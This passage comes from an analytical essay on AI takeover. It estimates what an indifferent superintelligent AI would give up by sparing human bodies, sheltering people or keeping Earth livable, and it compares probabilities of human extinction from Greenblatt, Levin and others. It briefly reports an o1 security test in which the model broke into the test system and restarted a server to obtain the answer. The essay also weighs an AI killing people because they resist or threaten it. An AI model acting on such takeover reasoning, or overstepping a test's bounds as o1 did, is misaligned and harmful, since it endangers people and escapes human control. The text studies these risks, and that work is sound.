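Errors in the thresholds change the dates little. If the true limit were ten times higher, 2 percent growth would reach it 116 years later, and yearly doubling would reach it a little over three years later. Balbi and Lingam find that an Earth-like planet stays habitable for less than about 1,000 years of growth at 1 percent or more, and they also note that errors in the threshold would change their result little.

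The growth rate has a much larger effect, and nobody can know that it will last. Balbi and Lingam quote the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who calculated in 1969 that heat from human energy use would rival the energy from the Sun in less than two hundred years. Energy use was then growing by about 5 percent a year. If that had continued, people would now be using around 100 TW instead of 19. Balbi and Lingam put the average since 1800 at about 2 percent a year, but their own totals for 1800 and 2022 give 1.5 percent. At that rate, the waits in the 2 percent column would be about a third longer.

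Part of the AI industry has already doubled its capacity in under a year, though yearly doubling sounds far-fetched for a whole economy. The IEA reports that the capacity of data centres designed specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months, which means it doubled about every 11 months. These data centres grew by drawing chips, turbines and labour from an economy thousands of times their size, and they already face shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections. The IEA expects all data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, which implies growth of 14 percent a year. It also estimates that the economic growth AI brings would raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4 percent by 2035.

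For the whole economy to double every year, machines would have to build the mines, factories and power plants as well as the data centres. Energy alone wouldn't rule this out, since a solar panel today generates as much energy in about a year as it took to make. No one knows whether robots could do the rest of the work that fast.

More efficient computing has not stopped data centres' electricity use from growing so far. According to the IEA, the energy an AI system uses for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet data centres used 17 percent more electricity in 2025, partly because people gave AI systems harder tasks. Some of these tasks use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

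The dates also apply only if the industry stays on Earth. Balbi and Lingam describe three possible futures for a species whose energy use is growing: it continues growing until it destroys its habitat, its growth slows or stops, or it moves its industry into space, where it can spread its heat over a much larger area. An indifferent AI might leave Earth early because sunlight is more plentiful in space. It would have to leave within about three doublings to avoid taking an area equal to all cropland, and within about seven or eight to avoid 6°C of warming from reactors.

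Finally, the table assumes that nobody sets a limit. Governments could cap waste heat or keep solar farms off good soil, as many countries already restrict building on farmland. Balbi and Lingam mention that industry could also offset its heat by putting reflective particles in the air or shades in space, although these would reduce the sunlight that solar panels collect. People would have more than a century to agree on such limits if industry grew by 2 percent a year, but only about three years before the first row of the table if it doubled every year. An AI that had escaped human control would also have no reason to obey the limits.

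## What it would cost to spare people, or the habitat they need

Accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, sometimes argue that a powerful AI would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. Yudkowsky responded in MIRI's 2024 *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He wrote that an AI would give up very little of the Sun's energy by leaving Earth its sunlight, but that an AI that didn't care about people would take the sunlight anyway.

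How much matter, energy and time the AI would give up depends on what it spares. It could leave human bodies alone and take everything around them. It could ruin the planet but keep people alive in shelters. Or it could keep the Earth livable, which would mean giving up far more than either of the other options.

### Leaving bodies alone

An AI that left human bodies alone would give up about 3.3 EJ of heat and some elements that are easier to get from rock, air and seawater. An industry 100 times the size of today's economy would use that much energy in half an hour.

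An AI might even save money by leaving people alone. The 40 kilowatt-hours of electricity from one body would be worth $1.60 at $40 per megawatt-hour. A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* points out that people would fight anyone who tried to take them apart, and that other AIs might stop trusting an AI that did this. At today's prices, the AI would lose money if its costs came to $2 a person. Another commenter replies that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone at almost no cost. In that case it would profit from taking the bodies, but only by about $1.60 each.

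Leaving bodies alone wouldn't keep anyone alive, however, if the AI took the farmland or overheated the planet.

### Keeping people in shelters

Yudkowsky puts the power needed to keep 8 billion people alive at 800 gigawatts (0.8 TW), or 2 parts in 10^15 of the Sun's output. That figure covers only the energy in their food, and growing the food in a sealed shelter would take more power. If farms under lamps turned 1 percent of their electricity into food energy, they would need 80 TW. Another 20 TW for air, water and cooling would bring the total to 100 TW, or 12,500 watts per person.

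The 100 TW is still only 3 parts in 10^13 of the Sun's output. But it is five times what the world economy uses now, so an AI couldn't shelter everyone this way until its industry had grown. Leaving the present cropland to farmers would mean giving up more power in the long run, since solar farms on the same land could supply 200 TW.

The cost can also be expressed as a delay. If an industry uses P terawatts and doubles in a time T, setting aside a fixed C terawatts puts it behind by roughly

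delay ≈ 1.44 × T × C / P

For an industry 100 times the size of today's that doubles every year, this gives

1.44 × 365 days × 100 / 1,900 ≈ 28 days

If the industry doubled every month, the delay would be a little over two days. Building the shelters would add less. At 100 tonnes per person, they would weigh 800 Gt, under 1 percent of what an economy of that size would have built if its structures had grown in step with its energy use.

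Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considers an option that would take even fewer resources, in which the AI scans people's brains and runs them as software. He guesses that this might use about a trillionth of the AI's resources, but counts it as death for anyone who wouldn't accept it on reflection.

### Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere after the physicist Freeman Dyson. Earth would then get sunlight only if the AI left a gap. Yudkowsky calculates the cost from the share of the Sun's light that Earth intercepts, which is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit:

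π × (6.37 × 10^6 m)² / (4π × (1.496 × 10^11 m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

He compares this with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion, for $77.

The figure is right for the light that lands on Earth, but a gap has to be larger than that because the Sun is a disc and not a point. For Earth to see the whole disc, the gap must let through light from every part of it. The light that reaches Earth forms a cone, as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as Earth at the other. At Mercury's distance, 39 percent of the way to Earth, the cone's radius is

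0.61 × 696,000 km + 0.39 × 6,400 km ≈ 429,000 km

A round gap of that size takes up 1.4 × 10^-5 of the shell, about 30,000 times Yudkowsky's share. Most of the light passing through it misses Earth.

The gap also has to follow Earth. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that this is awkward because collectors nearer the Sun orbit faster than Earth does. At Mercury's distance, each collector in the plane of Earth's orbit would pass between Earth and the Sun every 116 days, for up to six and a half hours, and could turn edge-on during that time to let the light through. A simpler design would leave a band open all the way round the shell so that sunlight could always reach Earth, but the band would take up 0.7 percent of the shell.

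| Distance of the collectors from the Sun | Gap that follows Earth | Permanent band |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of Earth's distance | 1 part in 2,300 | 4% |
| Mercury's distance | 1 part in 73,000 | 0.7% |
| Venus's distance | 1 part in 1.2 million | 0.2% |
| Beyond Earth's orbit | no gap needed | no gap needed |

With collectors at Mercury's distance, the request to Arnault would rise from $77 to $2.3 million for the moving gap, or to $1.3 billion for the band. The AI could avoid nearly all of this extra loss by putting more collectors beyond Earth to catch the light that misses it. It would then lose only the 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output that lands on Earth, plus whatever it spends on the outer collectors. It could also close the shell completely and light Earth with lamps, which would use 9 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output if they were 50 percent efficient.

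### Heat from the collectors

Outer collectors don't solve the problem of heat. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains that a Dyson sphere must radiate all the energy it consumes as heat, except any it sends out in another form, such as radio waves. A complete shell therefore gives off as much power as the Sun, but as infrared. If it radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive an average of 340 watts per square metre of infrared on top of its normal sunlight. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, this would warm Earth by about 70°C if Earth absorbed all of it, even without feedbacks.

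Without a gap in the shell, Earth would probably be hot and dark, because the shell's infrared would carry more heat than the sunlight Earth now absorbs. Collectors in space cool Earth only if they send their waste heat elsewhere. Even 1 extra watt per square metre would warm Earth by nearly a degree. To stay below that, the shell would have to send Earth less than 0.3 percent of the infrared it would send by default. Nobody seems to have worked out what that would cost.

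Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, considers a shell of ordinary solar cells around the Sun, which work badly when hot. He finds that life on Earth could continue only if the shell were outside Earth's orbit, and even then it would warm the planet. As a compromise, he suggests a partial shell at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would turn 4 percent of the Sun's output into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3°C. According to pv magazine, it would cover 22 percent of a full sphere at that distance.

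Peters estimates that this arrangement would need 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. Sunlight there is 30 times weaker than at Mercury's distance, so each square metre collects much less. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* finds that adding mass beyond a small sphere gains very little, which favours hot collectors close to the Sun. The design that saves the AI the most material is therefore among the worst for Earth, and that saving may matter far more to the AI than the sunlight that falls on Earth.

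Keeping Earth livable also means leaving most of its rock in place. Earth holds about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so this would noticeably reduce the supply for an AI that needed rock and metal quickly. But Earth holds only 0.2 percent of the mass of all the planets, and 3 parts in a million of the Solar System's mass including the Sun.

### How a delay becomes a share of resources

All these amounts would be negligible to an AI that planned to spread to other galaxies. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) estimates that a civilisation able to use all the starlight it could ever reach would have about 4 × 10^46 watts. The sunlight that falls on Earth is 4 parts in 10^30 of that. If such an AI spared the Earth, it would lose more from the delay than from the energy or matter it gave up.

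Time matters because the accelerating expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Ord calculates that light leaving Earth today could eventually reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light-years away, measured by their present distance. That sphere contains about 20 billion galaxies, and its radius shrinks by about one light-year a year. A sphere's volume shrinks three times as fast as its radius in percentage terms:

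3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10^9) ≈ 1 part in 5.5 billion a year

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies, a year. A one-month delay therefore loses about one part in 60 billion. Spacecraft slower than light would reach fewer galaxies, but delay would lose much the same share of them at any speed above 2 percent of the speed of light.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
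| 2 days | 1 part in a trillion |
| 1 month | 1 part in 60 billion |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion |
| 5 years | 1 part in a billion |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |

Ord's horizon agrees with the one in the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), but both depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating forever. Ord warns that this isn't settled. If the acceleration ended, galaxies might never pass out of reach, and delay would mean losing less.

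By coincidence, an AI that stayed in the Solar System would lose about the same fraction of its resources by waiting. The Sun will shine for roughly another 5 billion years, so a year without collectors wastes one part in 5 billion of its remaining light. For this AI, though, giving up the sunlight that falls on Earth would lose more energy than a short delay. That sunlight is 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output, so giving it up for good would lose as much as a delay of two years and three months.

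### How long the delay would be

Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by about a month, and estimates that killing people would increase its resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industry by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He expects that even preserving the Earth would reduce the AI's long-run resources by less than a billionth.

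Neither shows a calculation for the month, but a rough one is possible. To protect the climate, the AI would have to stop expanding on Earth early and continue in space. If it sent up machines amounting to a quarter of its industry on Earth, and they multiplied as fast in space as on the ground, they would need two doublings to match that industry. If it could send only a thousandth, they would need ten.

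| Industry doubles every | Two doublings | Share of galaxies lost | Ten doublings | Share of galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| week | 2 weeks | 8 × 10^-12 | 10 weeks | 4 × 10^-11 |
| month | 2 months | 3 × 10^-11 | 10 months | 1.7 × 10^-10 |
| year | 2 years | 4 × 10^-10 | 10 years | 2 × 10^-9 |

These estimates of the delay are probably too high, because an AI that ignored the climate would also have to move into space eventually and would lose some of the same time. Even so, the delay would be about a month only if industry doubled every week or two. With yearly doubling, it could well be several years. Greenblatt's limit of a billionth is safer than his one-month figure, since it allows for a delay of five years.

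The table below compares the three options. The delays in the last two rows assume that industry doubles every year, and the second row also assumes that it has already grown to 100 times today's size.

| What the AI spares | Energy it gives up | Delay | Share of galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies only | 3.3 EJ, once | half an hour at most, at 100 times today's energy use | 10^-14 |
| People, in shelters | 100 TW | about a month | 2 × 10^-11 |
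| The Earth as a place to live | 173,500 TW of sunlight | 2 to 10 years | 4 × 10^-10 to 2 × 10^-9 |

The resources needed rise more than a thousandfold from the first row to the second, and roughly 20- to 100-fold from the second to the third. An AI that cared only slightly about people might therefore provide shelters but not spare the Earth.

### Whether an AI would pay

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that sparing people would take few resources, but reply that people leave countless things undone that would take little effort. The website for their book If Anyone Builds It gives the example of keeping a pile of forty-one stones in the house, which would take almost no effort and which hardly anyone does. An AI would use 800 gigawatts to keep people alive only if it preferred that to everything else it could do with the power.

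Greenblatt agrees that if AIs held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. The two sides disagree about how likely an AI is to be completely indifferent. Christiano argues that if sparing people took only a billionth of an AI's resources, even a very weak preference for or against human survival would outweigh anything the AI could gain in resources. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that on preserving nature, or on respecting gods they were fairly sure didn't exist.

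Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay made a similar point about Arnault, who has given around $100 million to charity, or nearly 0.1 percent of his wealth. Yudkowsky answers that a willingness to give doesn't help any particular cause, because Arnault would run out of money after about 2 billion gifts of $77, and there are many more possible gifts than that. This is a fair reply when the recipient is a stranger to Arnault. It is weaker for humanity, because humans would have built the AI and supplied most of its training data, and the AI would have to deal with them in one way or another.

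Yudkowsky also argues that powerful AIs will tend to pursue their goals relentlessly, because companies train them on hard problems and replace the ones that give up. His example is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The server it was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model found another way into the test system and restarted the server with an added command that gave it the answer. He also cites the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn.

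Game-playing programs also provide evidence for the other side. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes how AlphaGo, which was trained to win at Go by any margin, often gives away points near the end of a game it is certain to win. Programs trained to win by as many points as possible don't do this. A highly skilled program can therefore take less than it could, if its goal has an upper limit. Yudkowsky's deeper argument is that an AI with one unlimited goal among many would still take all the energy it could, and that an AI with only limited goals might build a successor without limits. Both are possible, but a Go program can't show how often either would happen.

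People probably couldn't buy the sunlight that reaches Earth. If it were turned into electricity at 20 percent efficiency and sold at $40 per megawatt-hour, it would be worth about $12 quadrillion a year, around 100 times what the world economy produces. The price of electricity would collapse long before anyone sold that much, but people would still have to offer something that an AI couldn't get more cheaply elsewhere.

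### Caring about a share or about an amount

An AI could care a little about people in two ways. It might be willing to use a billionth of whatever it owned to keep them alive. Greenblatt has this kind of motivation in mind, and it would probably be enough, because sparing people would take so few resources. But the AI might instead value people at some fixed amount, and then a larger universe would make it less likely to spare them.

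A commenter on the notes from Redwood Research imagines an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 point and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. To this AI, eight billion lives are worth 8 million stars. The commenter suggests that it would slow its expansion to save everyone, since the stars within its reach are worth far more than that.

Ord's figures suggest otherwise. He estimates that the reachable galaxies contain at least 10^21 stars, so a year's delay loses at least 2 × 10^11 of them:

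8 × 10^6 / (2 × 10^11) = 4 × 10^-5 years, or about 21 minutes

The AI would wait 21 minutes to save everyone, but not a month. It does care about people, but a month's delay would lose it billions of stars, even though that is a tiny share of its 10^21.

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he expects such an AI to build a version it preferred rather than keep the people who already exist.

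### Greenblatt's probabilities and Levin's reply

Greenblatt estimates what would happen if AIs with goals their developers never intended took over. He puts the chance that they would have at least a slight motivation to keep people alive at about 85 percent, and the chance that a slight motivation wouldn't be enough at about 20 percent:

0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 70%

He then allows for stronger motivations, and for AIs that don't want rapid growth, which raises the chance of survival a little. His estimates for the different causes of death are:

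| Cause | Chance that everyone dies | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AIs that want people dead | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | about 25% of people die on average |

Together these give about a 25 percent chance of extinction. In the remaining 75 percent of cases he expects about 35 percent of people to die, so the average toll is

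0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 50%

Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The result depends mostly on the 85 percent chance that the AI would have some motivation to spare people, either from its own preferences or because others, such as aliens it met later, would compensate it for keeping people alive. The commenter who proposed the points for lives and stars puts the chance of even a little caring at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Using that figure instead of 85 percent lowers the result of the first calculation from about 70 percent to between 8 and 12 percent. Greenblatt and the commenter could agree on the physical resources needed to spare people, so better measurements of sunlight or land wouldn't narrow their disagreement.

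In a reply to Greenblatt, Levin expects AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 63 percent chance that it kills less than 1 percent of people, an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent, and a 29 percent chance of extinction or of a few survivors kept as if in a zoo. These figures include futures in which AI does not take over. If it does, he expects 89 percent of people to die on average.

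His main reason is that people would fight back as the oceans boiled, and an AI that had been willing to let them live might then kill them all to end the threat. He adds that hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. He also compares this with fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board.

The point about resistance is sound, because Greenblatt's estimate of what an AI would give up to spare people assumes that they wouldn't resist. The airliner comparison is much weaker. Crashes kill everyone or almost nobody because of how bodies respond to sudden deceleration, which has little to do with how an AI would treat a population spread over a planet. Levin also doubts that an AI would consider losses in distant galaxies at all, since today's systems tend to misbehave erratically. If he is right, the small sacrifice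 needed to spare people protects them less than Greenblatt supposes.

### Impatience, rivals and threats

Delay is a small loss only if the AI is patient. Greenblatt says that a slight motivation to spare people might not be enough if the AI lost much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. Even an AI that valued each year only 1 percent less than the year before would count a month's delay as a 0.08 percent loss, which is 50 million times the loss in galaxies. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would have less reason to attempt a takeover and more reason to accept a deal with people.

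An AI with a rival would lose even more by sparing the Earth. Suppose two AIs of equal size are competing for everything, and one of them loses a month by sparing the Earth. If their industries double every month, it ends up half the size of its rival and gets a third of the total instead of half. If they double every year, it gets about 48.6 percent. Either loss is far larger than one part in 60 billion. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover. Soares expects one AI to win too quickly for a long fight over resources. The two AIs could keep their shares unchanged by agreeing to both spare the Earth, but only if each could check that the other did so.

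The estimate for sparing people also leaves out the threat they might pose to the AI. Christiano thinks this matters mostly for weaker AIs, which might carry out threats to make people back down, or might have no way to be safe from people without killing them. He argues that a more advanced AI could make itself almost perfectly safe with less than a trillionth of its resources. For example, guarding every person in a shelter with machines that used 1,000 watts per person would take 8 TW, less than a tenth of the power needed to keep those people alive. But 8 TW is more than 40 percent of the power the world uses today, so for an AI that had only just taken over, killing people would take far fewer resources than guarding them.
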